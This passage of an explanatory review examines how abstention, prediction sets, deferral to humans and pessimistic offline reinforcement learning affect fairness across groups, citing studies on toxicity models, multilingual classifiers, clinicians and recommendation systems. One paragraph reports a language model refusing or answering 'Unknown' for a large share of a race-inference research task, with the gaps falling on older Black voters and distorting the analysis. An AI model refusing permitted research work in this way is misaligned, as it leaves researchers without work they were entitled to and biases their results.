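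Surana's experiment may be a poor test of the method. Surana had slowed the rate at which training shifts weight between groups. Comments that mention no identity still had 83 per cent of the weight, compared with their 91 per cent share of the test set. Surana also split the comments by several identities, whereas Jones and colleagues used only four groups in their version of the data. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a model trained for group fairness can abstain safely.

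Both of Surana's alternatives to standard training also produced more confident false alarms. Among harmless comments that mention white people, the standard model gave 0.5 per cent a toxicity score above 0.9. The figure was 9.3 per cent with group DRO and 10.4 per cent with extra weight for rare groups. A website that automatically removed anything above 0.9 would have deleted far more harmless comments with either of the models meant to be fairer.

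### Evidence on groups of people

Surana's standard model also shows that abstention can help unevenly. Before abstaining, it made more errors on comments that mentioned an identity than on those that did not. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

| Comments that mention | No abstention | 80% coverage | 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| white people | 19.9 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Muslims | 9.3 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
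| women | 3.6 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| men | 5.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

Abstention narrowed the gap in percentage points for all four groups, but the error rate on comments about white people stayed high. Surana puts it at 14 per cent or more at every level of coverage, although the gaps in the table imply roughly 12 per cent at 70 per cent coverage. Either figure is many times the overall rate of 0.75 per cent. The model was often confident when it made these mistakes. For instance, it gave a score of 0.88 to a harmless comment that condemned the Nazis in Charlottesville.

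The test set contained only 276 comments that mentioned white people, so the exact rates are uncertain. The groups also describe what a comment is about, and anyone can write a comment about white people or Muslims. Someone who often discusses race will run into these errors whatever their background.

In *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021), Shah, Bu and colleagues studied models that predict a number, such as a patient's medical costs for the year, and abstain when the expected error is large. They used insurance records from 662 women and 338 men. As one model answered fewer cases, its predictions became more accurate for women and less accurate for men.

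Shah and colleagues built an artificial example to show how this can happen. As a certain measurement rises, outcomes become less predictable for the majority, who make up nine-tenths of the people, and more predictable for the minority. A model that is not told who belongs to which group learns mostly from the majority, so it treats a low measurement as a sign that its prediction is reliable. As it abstains more often, it keeps making predictions for the minority's least predictable cases and abstains on their most predictable ones. The problem can arise even if the average prediction is equally good for both groups, because the model misjudges how uncertain its predictions are for the minority.

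In the example, abstention helped both groups when the uncertainty estimate left out that measurement, though overall accuracy fell slightly. Shah and colleagues proposed the standard that every group's error should fall whenever coverage falls. They proved that a model meets this standard if its internal summary of a person already contains everything group membership could add about the outcome.

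The insurance result is fragile, because the researchers tested on about 200 people, a fifth of the records, and a different type of network became less accurate for both sexes as it abstained more. In data on violent crime in 1,994 American communities, abstention tended to reduce the error both in communities where at least 20 per cent of residents were Black and in the rest, even in the model without any fairness correction.

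*FairlyUncertain* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2024) reports less alarming results, but they offer little hope that abstention will make decisions fairer. The study let models abstain on five standard datasets, including one for predicting whether a person has a high income. On the income data, its most accurate method answered 83 per cent of cases and cut the error rate from 22 to 18 per cent. The model predicted a high income more often for the advantaged group than for the disadvantaged group, and abstention barely changed this gap, which went from 18 to 19 percentage points. Across the datasets, abstention sometimes widened the gap between groups and sometimes narrowed it, no more consistently than random abstention did.

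That difference is a poor guide to whether answers get worse, since even a perfect model would predict high incomes more often for a group that has more of them. Rosenblatt and Witter also measured equalised odds, which compares the groups' predictions among people with the same true outcome. On the income data, the gap on this measure fell from 17 points to 15, but random abstention produced the same fall, and the margin of error was about 5 points. Their results contradict earlier claims that abstention makes predictions fairer, but do not show that it generally makes them less fair. The people who still got an answer mostly resembled the whole population, and the largest differences tended to be in characteristics such as marital status and sex.

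### When a group simply gets fewer answers

Jones and colleagues left the fairness of unequal coverage to later work. The clearest evidence now comes from comparing languages. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial services that sort a user's message into one of a fixed list of categories and give a probability for each. They sent 1,000 requests of the kind people make to a voice assistant, each in 51 languages, and set a single threshold of 0.9, below which a request would go to a person.

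The confidence of OpenAI's gpt-6-luna passed the threshold on 59 per cent of the English requests, 36 per cent of the Swahili ones and 27 per cent of the Javanese ones. The model recognised a request for the time in all three languages, but with a confidence of 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese, so only the English speaker would have got an automatic answer. All three services had higher coverage in English than in any other language.

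The answers that passed were rarely wrong. The highest error rate for any language in any service was 8.2 per cent, compared with 3.6 to 5.1 per cent for English. The main loss here is therefore in coverage, and many of the withheld answers were right. With gpt-6-luna, 32 per cent of all Swahili requests would have gone to a person even though the model had chosen the correct category, compared with 22 per cent in English.

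Part of the gap is justified caution, because the models were less accurate in most other languages. But the gap remained when Yao and colleagues looked only at requests that a model got right in both English and the other language. The English versions of these requests passed 8.6 to 11.7 points more often on average, depending on the service. Translating English requests into other languages doesn't fully explain the gap either. Yao and colleagues also tested 622 requests written by native speakers of 16 African languages. Among those that the model got right in both versions, the English translations passed 25 to 33 points more often than the originals.

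Calibration, a common check for unreliable confidence, can miss this gap. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. It can be well calibrated in two languages and still have fewer highly confident answers in one of them. For gpt-6-luna, Yao and colleagues detected no difference in calibration between English and any other language. Choosing a separate threshold for each language, so that about 5 per cent of the answers would be wrong in each, still left English coverage 17 to 19 points above the average of the others.

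On a harder task, judging how two sentences relate, the answers that passed the threshold were also less reliable in some languages. In Urdu, 29 per cent of these answers were wrong. The same rule can therefore leave speakers with mainly fewer answers on one task and less accurate answers on another.

Models can abstain at similar rates across groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) describes models that predict how school pupils will answer mathematics questions. With an overall abstention rate of 20 per cent, they abstained on 19 to 22 per cent of cases for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender. They abstained more often for older year groups (22 to 29 per cent) than for younger ones (15 to 18 per cent), probably because older pupils get harder questions.

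The way a system measures confidence can matter as much as the model it uses. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) compared two confidence scores from the same image models, without changing the models' answers. The first score was the best label's lead over the runner-up, and the second was the strength of the best label alone. On the bird photographs, with a target of 80 per cent coverage, the least-answered group fell 13 to 22 percentage points below overall coverage with the first score and 4 to 6 points below with the second. However, the second score raised the overall error rate by about 2 points.

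On another set of photographs, the second score raised the worst group's error rate by 5 to 7 points and did not reliably even out coverage. For one model, adding random noise to the first score would have done at least as well on both coverage and errors. Enough noise always evens out coverage, because a random score is unrelated to group, but it also discards good answers and keeps bad ones. The groups in these tests were backgrounds and settings, not people, so the figures don't measure how large such gaps would be between demographic groups.

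Low coverage can also harm people who never asked the model anything. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, asked language models to infer the race of about 18,000 North Carolina voters from their names, as researchers do when they study inequality. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only half of the voters, and 89.3 per cent of those labels were correct. It refused to answer for 21 per cent of voters and answered "Unknown" for most of the others it left unlabelled. A conventional program was correct for 90.0 per cent of the voters Haiku had labelled, so much of Haiku's apparent accuracy came from skipping difficult names.

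The "Unknown" answers fell disproportionately on older Black voters, so the Black voters who remained in the data were younger than Black voters as a whole. This partly explains why Pipal and colleagues found that an analysis based on Haiku's labels overstated the age gap between white and Black voters by 6.0 years, when the true gap was 4.3.

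## What happens to people whose cases are handed to a human?

When a model abstains, a person usually takes over. Developers often simulate the outcome by taking decisions that people made without AI and inserting them wherever the model would have abstained. This assumes that people who know the AI has abstained decide as they would without AI. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states.

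### How clinicians decide after the AI abstains

Each clinician judged nine written cases based on real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure (severe shortness of breath). For each case, they rated how likely it was that each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was contributing, and then chose treatments. They had no AI for the first three cases. For the other six, clinicians were randomly assigned to see either all of a model's predictions or a version that withheld its worst predictions and displayed "the model defers to you" instead.

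The model made 135 predictions about 45 patients. The table covers the 28 worst predictions, about 10 per cent of which were right.

| | No AI | Bad prediction shown | AI abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Missed diagnoses, where the condition was present | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses, where it was absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |

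Abstaining undid most of the damage that bad advice did to diagnosis and about half of the damage to treatment. But clinicians now made different mistakes. Missed diagnoses rose from 39 per cent without AI to 46 per cent, and missed treatments from 31 to 42 per cent. The paper's headline figures of 18 and 35 per cent are relative increases. The absolute increases are 7 and 11 percentage points, and only the one for treatments was statistically significant. A later revision, retitled *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives*, reports slightly lower diagnostic accuracy (63 per cent without AI, 53 per cent with bad advice and 62 per cent when the AI abstained) but the same pattern.

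Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the model's abstention to mean that the condition was absent. Everyone who saw abstentions had first answered a question confirming that an abstention did not mean this, so a warning in the instructions may not be enough. Alternatively, the conditions the model did score may have come to mind more easily.

The cases the model handled badly also seem to have been hard for people. Without AI, the clinicians correctly diagnosed 66 per cent of them, compared with 80 per cent of the cases the model handled well. If that holds elsewhere, a person whose case the model cannot handle will often reach a human who also finds it difficult.

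A real system would probably be worse than this one at choosing when to abstain. Jabbour and colleagues used the correct answers to decide which predictions to withhold, but a working model can only use its own confidence, which is sometimes misplaced.

The study compares types of clinician but not groups of patients. The accuracy of physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who have shorter training than doctors, fell from 72 to 51 per cent when they saw bad predictions and recovered to 66 per cent when the model abstained. Doctors' accuracy fell from 65 to 59 per cent and recovered to 63. The samples were too small to test these differences, but the harm from a model's mistake may depend partly on which type of clinician handles the case.

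As a rough calculation, suppose that a model abstains on 10 per cent of patients from a common group and 30 per cent from a rare, unfamiliar one, and that clinicians react as they did in the experiment. For every 100 patients in each group who need treatment, abstention would add about 1 missed treatment in the common group and 3 in the rare group, compared with having no AI. The rare group would also gain less from the model's good predictions, which raised diagnostic accuracy from 80 to about 86 per cent in the study.

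Research that did compare groups is more reassuring. Vanderbilt University's *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026) describes a study of hiding an AI's poor predictions from clinicians. Fairness was measured by differences in error rates between groups. When the AI was better than the clinicians, hiding its poor predictions improved overall performance without reducing fairness. When the clinicians were better, their judgement alone was often at least as fair as the combination of clinicians and AI.

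### A shortlist instead of silence

An uncertain system can also give the human a prediction set, a list of possible answers built to contain the right one with a stated probability. The usual way to build such lists is conformal prediction, which works with any model.

Suppose a model lists possible occupations for a person in a photograph, and the developer wants the list to include the right answer at least 90 per cent of the time. The developer takes 19 photographs with known answers and finds the second-lowest probability that the model gave to a right answer, say 0.15. The list for a new photograph then contains every occupation that the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the 19, the probability of its right answer is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so the list includes that answer in at least 18 cases out of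 20.

If the model rates a picture 80 per cent guitarist and 12 per cent singer, the list is just "guitarist". If it rates a picture 35 per cent farmer, 30 per cent labourer, 20 per cent craftsman and 10 per cent repairman, the list has three entries, and the human can see from its length that the prediction is uncertain.

In work on prediction sets, "coverage" means the share of lists that contain the right answer. (In selective prediction, it means the share of cases that get an answer at all.) Coverage of 90 per cent is an average, so it could be 92 per cent for nine-tenths of the population and 72 per cent for everyone else. To prevent this, Romano and colleagues proposed "equalized coverage" in *With Malice Towards None* (2019), meaning that every group should have the same coverage.

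The simplest method is to calibrate separately for each group. If the model is bad at recognising older people's occupations, their cut-off might fall to 0.05, while the cut-off for younger people rises to 0.25. The uncertain picture above would then get a list of four occupations if it showed an older person and two if it showed a younger one.

The argument for this approach is that it is honest. Whoever receives the list can rely on the 90 per cent coverage whatever group the person belongs to, and a longer list shows that the prediction is less certain. But Romano and colleagues described equal coverage with equal lengths as a landmark of truly fair treatment, and wrote that a difference in length should prompt the user to collect more data.

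With fewer than nine calibration examples from a group, the method can guarantee 90 per cent coverage for that group only by listing every possible answer. The number of groups also grows quickly, since ten yes-or-no characteristics make 1,024 combinations. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) still treats equalized coverage as a practical compromise, though one that may require longer lists. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) proposes a different standard, equal coverage among people with the same true outcome, and finds that the two standards are generally incompatible.

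### Equal coverage, unequal help

All these standards concern the list, but the person in the photograph is affected by what the human decides after reading it. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues measured those decisions in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024). They recruited 600 people online, 200 for each of three tasks: naming an occupation from a photograph seen for one second, an occupation from a short biography, or an emotion from a voice recording. Each participant made 50 judgements, either without help or with one of three kinds of list, all designed for 90 per cent coverage.

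The table shows how much each of two kinds of list multiplied the odds of a correct answer, compared with no help. A value of 1 means the list made no difference.

| Task | Person judged | Ordinary lists | Equal-coverage lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | looks under 25 | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| | looks 25 to 65 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| | looks over 65 | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| | age unclear | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| Biographies | women | 1.46 | 1.91 |
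| | men | 1.63 | 1.44 |
| Voices | women | 1.34 | 1.43 |
| | men | 1.36 | 1.12 |

If people get 70 per cent of answers right without help, an odds ratio of 1.37 raises that to about 76 per cent and one of 0.91 lowers it to about 68 per cent. Cresswell and colleagues divided the odds ratio for the group that benefited most by the odds ratio for the group that benefited least. With equal-coverage lists, the result grew from 1.26 to 1.51 for photographs, from 1.12 to 1.33 for biographies and from 1.01 to 1.28 for voices.

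Their explanation is that people do better with short lists, especially lists with a single entry. Ordinary lists contain the right answer too rarely for groups on which the model is less accurate, and more often than necessary for groups on which it is more accurate. Equalising this rate, known as coverage, makes the lists longer for the first groups and shorter for the second, so the people for whom the model was already most accurate get the most useful advice. In the photographs, the largest gap in coverage between age groups shrank from 11.4 to 2.6 points, while the largest gap in average list length grew from 0.75 entries to 3.16.

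Only the photograph task includes a clearly underrepresented group. People who looked over 65 appeared in 299 of the 4,000 calibration photographs, and the model was least accurate for them. Their odds ratio of 0.91 was not statistically distinguishable from 1, so the experiment does not establish that equal coverage harmed them. Women and men were about equally common in the other two tasks, so those results are better evidence about differences in difficulty than about scarcity. In the biographies, equal coverage also moved the advantage from men to women, and women did much better with it than with ordinary lists.

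Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalized set size, which means giving every group lists of the same average length. Across their experiments, gaps in benefit between groups were much more closely associated with gaps in list length than with gaps in coverage. One result does not fit this pattern well. The remaining kind of list in the study, which fixes the average length over all cases, gave women and men in the biographies almost exactly equal lengths, yet the ratio between their odds ratios was 1.34, the highest for that task.

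Keeping lists the same length for every group also has a drawback that an accuracy score can hide. If the model's predictions are worse for one group, equally short lists will omit the right answer more often for that group, and readers won't be able to tell from the list. This does little harm in a quiz about occupations, but in a hospital, a short list that omits the patient's disease could be worse than a long one that slows the doctor down.

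### When a long list is the only honest one

In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with language models instead of people making the decisions. They added an income-prediction task and tested five ways of building lists. On all four tasks, methods with smaller gaps in coverage tended to produce larger gaps in benefit, while methods with smaller gaps in list length tended to produce smaller gaps in benefit.

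The same one of the two methods was less fair whether people or language models made the decisions, but the degree of unfairness differed. In the voice task with equal-coverage lists, the odds ratio for the group that benefited most was 28 per cent above the other group's when people decided, and 79 per cent above it when a language model did. Cresswell also co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent replication.

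Liu and colleagues favour setting a separate cut-off for each cluster of answers instead of each group of people. Occupations of similar difficulty then share a cut-off, whoever is in the picture. Another method, which limits the length of each list, was fairest on photographs and biographies but improved accuracy least. This shows a weakness in the fairness measure, since an aid that helped nobody would count as perfectly fair.

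Making lists equally short would sometimes break the coverage guarantee. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), another team that includes Cresswell, point out that lists have to be longer on average when the available information makes the answer hard to predict. If four diagnoses are equally likely given everything in a patient's record, a list needs 3.6 of them on average to include the right one 90 per cent of the time. A list of two would include it half the time. A further test might shorten the list.

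Gao and colleagues also show that averages can mislead about which group has longer lists. In this invented example, women's lists are longer than men's in both occupations but shorter overall, because most of the women work in the occupation that is easier to recognise.

| | Easy occupation | Hard occupation | Share in the easy occupation | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.4 | 3.2 | 80% | 1.76 |
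| Men | 1.2 | 3.0 | 20% | 2.64 |

Gao and colleagues found such reversals in real biographies. With one way of scoring answers, they counted 20 across the occupations and coverage levels they examined, but only 2 after reweighting the data to make the women and men comparable. Equal overall coverage can also hide differences within occupations. In the same data, lists calibrated separately for women and men still differed in coverage by 16 points in the worst occupation. Adjusting the scores reduced this gap to 9 points while keeping the coverage guarantee for each sex.

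### Deferring only when the human would do better

Both abstention and shortlists leave open whether the human is any better than the model for the person concerned. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, built that question into the training, in a method called learning to defer. Chow's rule gives every abstention the same cost, *d*. Madras and colleagues replaced that constant with the loss that results from the human's decision in the particular case. The training then minimises

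total loss = Σ [(1 − *s*) × model's loss + *s* × human's loss],

where the sum runs over all cases and *s* is 1 if the model passes a case on and 0 if it decides the case itself. They proved that if the human is equally good at every case, the method is equivalent to ordinary abstention with a suitably chosen cost.

Otherwise, Chow's rule and learning to defer can lead to sharply different error rates. Say a model is wrong about 20 per cent of people in both group A and group B, while a human reviewer is wrong about 10 per cent of A and 30 per cent of B. A model that follows Chow's rule with *d* at 0.15 hands everybody to the reviewer, so the error rates are 10 and 30 per cent. A model that has learned to defer hands over group A and decides group B itself, so the rates are 10 and 20 per cent. Madras and colleagues likewise conclude that if doctors' decisions are biased against a group, a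 less biased model should probably defer less often on that group's cases.

This can leave unfamiliar people with an uncertain machine decision because the available humans would do worse. The method chooses the better of the model and the human but doesn't improve either. Madras and colleagues could add a penalty for unequal error rates in the combined decisions of model and human, so a model that looks fair by itself is still penalized if its deferrals make the final decisions unfair.

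The researchers tested the method on partly synthetic data with simulated decision makers, because records of real decisions were hard to obtain and evaluate. One simulated human was accurate, one was strongly biased, and one made more errors about some groups than others. The method made the combined decisions more accurate, fairer or both. The simulations could not show how real reviewers treat rarely seen people.

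Data about reviewers may be scarce for the same groups as other data. If an organisation has only 25 past decisions about members of group B, its estimate of a reviewer's 30 per cent error rate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The organisation could hardly tell that reviewer from one as good as the model. Madras and colleagues suggest combining decisions from many people, but this would hide the one reviewer who knows the group well.

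The method also treats the human's behaviour as fixed, but the clinicians in the respiratory study behaved differently when the model abstained. Unaided, they missed 31 per cent of the patients who needed a treatment; when they knew that the AI had abstained, they missed 42 per cent. A developer using the unaided figure would have a model that misses 36 per cent hand these patients to clinicians, although fewer would be missed if the model decided. Developers therefore need records of what people decide after a deferral, which exist only once a system is in use or on trial.

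### Waiting times and the quality of review

The participants in these experiments answered online surveys and received a case as soon as the model abstained, but in practice the case joins a queue. Even if the queue treats everyone alike, people whose cases the model hands to a human more often, such as the Swahili speakers in the language comparison described earlier, will spend more time waiting.

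Small groups can also wait longer for each review, even with the same number of staff per case. Suppose ten English-speaking reviewers can each handle ten cases an hour, and 80 cases arrive each hour. Under the usual assumptions of queueing theory (cases arrive at random and take varying amounts of time), the average wait before a review begins is a little over one minute. For one Swahili-speaking reviewer who works at the same speed and receives eight cases an hour, the average wait is 24 minutes. That reviewer has the same workload but no colleague to take the next case when one runs long.

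Neither Jabbour and colleagues nor Cresswell and colleagues measured whether reviewers take as much care over one group's cases as another's after a system hands them over. An organisation could find out by recording, for each group, how long people wait, how long the reviewer spends on the case, and how often an independent second reviewer disagrees with the decision. A deferral rate alone would not show how long people waited or how carefully their cases were reviewed.

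## Do pessimistic decision rules leave rarely seen people worse off?

When a system has to treat a case that no reviewer is free to take, it can still be cautious by pessimistically choosing an option with a long record over a promising one with a short record. Whether this harms a group with little data depends partly on how few records the group has, but more on how those records are split between the options.

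### Learning from records alone

In reinforcement learning, a system uses rewards to learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A game-playing program can learn by making millions of bad moves without harming anyone. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out that this does not work for patients or students, because accurate simulators of people are hard to build and experiments on real people can do serious harm. Offline reinforcement learning instead learns a policy from existing records, such as hospital files, without new experiments. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, argue that most real applications are offline because experiments would be unsafe, illegal or costly.

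Records only show the results of decisions that somebody actually made. If doctors rarely gave a drug to a certain kind of patient, the system has little information about how well it works for them and no way of getting more. The standard precaution is to score each option by its lower confidence bound:

score = average recorded outcome − *c*/√*n*,

where *n* is the number of records of that option and *c* sets the degree of pessimism. The penalty shrinks with the square root of the number of records, as the standard error does.

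A system that can experiment often adds a bonus for uncertainty instead, so that it tries little-known options and learns about them. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) explain in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* that the pessimistic penalty is this bonus with its sign flipped. Researchers have also applied the idea of an uncertainty bonus to hiring.

### How the penalty can cost a small group

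Suppose a clinic chooses between a default treatment X and a newer treatment Y. It scores outcomes from 0 to 1 and sets *c* to 1. In its records, X averages 0.60 and Y averages 0.70 for both of the groups below, and these averages are correct.

| | Records of X | Records of Y | Score of X | Score of Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.59 | 0.69 | Y |
| Small group | 400 | 25 | 0.55 | 0.50 | X |

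Each member of the small group gets the worse treatment and loses 0.10.

The group's size alone does not explain this. If the clinic had 25 records of each treatment for the small group, the penalties would be equal, Y would score 0.50 against 0.40, and the group's members would get Y. A group with 50 records can therefore do better than a group with 425 if most of the 425 are for the default.

The disadvantage can also grow. At first, Y would need 45 records to overtake X. But once everyone in the small group gets X, the records of X accumulate and its score climbs towards 0.60. Y would then need about 100 records, and it still has 25. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey, notes that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly recorded options even when their true value might be high.

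When a penalty is used to rank people instead of treatments, a group's size does matter by itself, as with the earlier deduction from noisy test scores. Suppose an outreach programme has too few places. Its estimated benefit is 0.20 for group A, from 10,000 records, and 0.25 for group B, from 100. The same penalty lowers these scores to 0.19 and 0.15, so group A goes first. The argument for some such adjustment, given in *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026), is that ranking patient groups by estimated benefit alone may send help to people for whom the benefit is uncertain.

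The clinic in the example keeps separate estimates for each group. If it pooled all its records, the penalty on Y would almost disappear and everyone would get Y. But as with the lender's pooled borrowers, this would be a mistake if the small group does better on X.

### Conservative Q-Learning

Most medical records describe too many different situations for a system to count the examples of each. A common alternative, introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), adjusts Q-values, which estimate the total reward from taking an action in a given situation and following the policy afterwards. During training, the method pushes down the Q-values of actions missing from the records and pushes up those of actions present in them. Under certain technical conditions, the policy's estimated value is then no higher than its true value.

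A method that stays close to past decisions depends on how good those decisions were. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows this with two simulated walking robots. The training records mixed an expert's movements with random ones, and Conservative Q-Learning performed worse as the random share grew. Some decline is expected with any method, since poor examples contain less useful information. But the result suggests a risk for patients whose group used to receive poor care, because a system trained on their records would stay close to that care.

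### What the guarantee covers

Jin and colleagues proved that a pessimistic policy falls short of the best policy by at most twice the sum of the penalties that the best policy would incur. The penalties have to be large enough to cover the errors in the estimates. For a single decision, the proof is short:

1. The chosen option is worth at least its score.
2. Its score is at least as high as the best option's score, or the system would have chosen the best option.
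3. The best option's score is at most two penalties below its true value: one because the estimate may be too low, and one because the rule subtracts it.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* that the same reasoning works for any option, not only the best one. A pessimistic rule therefore does almost as well as any option that the data cover well.

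For the large group in the clinic, the guarantee limits the loss to 0.02 per person. For the small group, comparing the clinic's choice directly with Y gives a limit of 0.40. Comparing it with X gives a tighter limit of 0.20, because the clinic's choice can be at most 0.10 worse than X, and X is 0.10 worse than Y. This is still ten times the large group's limit, and the small group's actual loss of 0.10 falls within it.

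Good coverage is harder to get when care involves a series of decisions. If staff chose at random between two options at each of ten visits, only about one patient in 1,024 would receive any particular sequence. That would be about ten patients in 10,000, and probably none in 400. Jiang and Xie call this the curse of horizon. Methods that assume a patient's current condition captures everything relevant about the past can avoid much of this problem by combining parts of different patients' histories, but they still need records of each step in a good plan. *Reinforcement Learning for Individual Optimal Policy from Heterogeneous Data* (2025) notes that data are less likely to provide such coverage for a particular subgroup than for the whole population.

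Changing the rule cannot remove this limit. Jin and colleagues proved that, for a class of problems with a simple linear structure, no method has a much better worst-case guarantee than the pessimistic rule. In *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback*, Gabbianelli, Papini and Neu (2022) say of a related problem that nobody can reasonably expect strong guarantees against the best policy if the records rarely include its actions.

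### What pessimism protects people from

Now suppose that Y is truly worth only 0.50 to the small group, but 25 lucky cases put its average at 0.62. A greedy rule, which picks the highest average and ignores uncertainty, chooses Y, and each patient does 0.10 worse than with X. The pessimistic rule scores Y at 0.42 and X at 0.55, so it keeps X and avoids the loss.

Jin and colleagues show that a rarely tried option can look best just because its average is noisy. This becomes more likely as the number of such options grows. If ten new treatments each succeed half the time and have 25 records each, the luckiest will have an average of about 0.65, so a greedy rule will often prefer it to X. A thinly represented group has the noisiest averages, so this mistake can also harm it the most.

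The table shows how often each rule would choose Y for the small group if the clinic repeatedly collected the same numbers of records. Each outcome is a success or a failure, and X succeeds 60 per cent of the time.

| True success rate of Y | Greedy rule picks Y | Pessimistic rule picks Y | Average loss, greedy | Average loss, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 85% | 30% | 0.015 | 0.070 |
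| 50% | 17% | under 1% | 0.017 | 0.001 |

Pessimism increases the group's loss by 0.055 per person when treatment Y is better than X and reduces it by 0.016 when Y is worse. It therefore helps on average only if the second case is at least three and a half times as common as the first.

Pessimism is more attractive when severe harm is possible. If a treatment kills one patient in a hundred, 25 records have a 78 per cent chance of including no deaths, while 10,000 records would include about a hundred.

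### Pessimism is one of several defensible rules

In theory, pessimism is only one of several rational choices. Xiao and colleagues studied rules that add α/√*n* to each option's average. A negative α makes the rule pessimistic, zero makes it greedy, and a positive α makes it optimistic. They proved that, for α within a certain range, all these rules are minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, which means that no other rule has a much smaller worst-case loss.

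The rules can still perform very differently in a particular case. If the records cover only bad options well, a pessimistic rule will choose one of them, while an optimistic rule will choose a good option with hardly any records. If the records cover a good option well, a pessimistic rule will tend to find it. Xiao and colleagues also proved that no rule comes close to the best achievable result in every case.

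There is a reason to prefer pessimism when there are many options. If a random half of the options are well recorded, pessimism has a better bound on its loss than optimism in at least 50 per cent of cases with two options, 83 per cent with four and 99.6 per cent with ten. In simulations, pessimism became the best of the three rules in most cases as the number of options grew.

However, past decisions about people are rarely random. If doctors steered a group away from a good treatment out of habit or prejudice, there will be few records of that group receiving the treatment that would help it. If they avoided the treatment because it harmed such patients, a pessimistic rule will rightly keep avoiding it. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) notes that pessimism outperforms optimism when the data come from a nearly optimal policy. The same penalty can therefore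 work well for a group that has had good care but harm one that has not.

Xiao and colleagues also found that pessimism beats the other two rules when each loss is measured relative to how hard it is to estimate the value of the best option. By this standard, a large loss is more acceptable when the best option has few records, as it does for the small group. The standard makes sense for judging an algorithm, but it is not a reason for the patients to accept a larger loss.

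### Video recommendations: the popular get more popular

The clearest experimental evidence that pessimism favours the familiar comes from research on video recommendation. In *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied systems that learn from past viewing records. The Matthew effect is the tendency of the rich to get richer. Here, it means that popular categories of video are recommended even more.

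Gao and colleagues tested their systems on data from 1,411 people who had each watched all 3,327 videos in a collection, so they knew how each person would respond to any recommendation. They subtracted a penalty for uncertainty from each video's estimated reward. As they strengthened the penalty, the systems more accurately predicted what people would watch next, but recommended more videos from the dominant categories, the 12 out of 31 that covered 80 per cent of items in the training data.

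The table compares three versions of the system on these data. The third also favours situations where earlier recommenders had shown users a wide range of videos.

| | No penalty | Penalty for uncertainty | Penalty and a preference for variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations from dominant categories | 36% | 48% | 38% |
| Average reward per video | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Videos before the user leaves | 15.6 | 12.8 | 26.7 |
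| Total reward | 12.0 | 11.4 | 20.5 |

The reward for a video is the time someone watched it divided by its length. The penalty raised the average reward per video but shortened the visit, which slightly lowered the total reward. On a second dataset, the penalty raised the share of dominant categories only from 31 to 34 per cent and left the total reward unchanged.

The users who leave are simulated. Gao and colleagues programmed them to quit when the system repeated a category too soon, so the harm from repetition is partly an assumption. To support it, they examined the records of 27,285 users of a video app and 120,322 users of a music service. Among people who were about equally active, those who got more repetition were generally less likely to return the next day. This is a correlation, so something else about those users may explain it.

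People with unusual tastes would presumably lose most when a system narrows its choices to popular categories, but the study's averages cannot confirm this because it does not compare groups of users. People who make less popular kinds of video would also lose viewers.

### Care management for Medicaid patients

There is much less evidence about patients. The most relevant work is *Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2025). It uses records from Waymark, a company that coordinates care for people on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. Waymark's staff decide whom to contact, whether to phone or visit, and when to involve a clinician, and the paper analyses 2.77 million of these decisions about 168,126 patients.

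Their system estimates the risk that a patient will soon need emergency care or a hospital bed. It excludes situations above a risk threshold, about 12 per cent of the total, and learns from the rest which of nine actions to recommend. An emergency or admission followed 1.82 per cent of all decisions but only 1.15 per cent of those below the threshold. This shows that the model can recognise patients in danger, but not that the recommendations prevent harm, because the model estimates risk from the patient's situation without considering which action staff would take. The system is cautious when risk is high, whereas the clinic's rule responds to scarce records.

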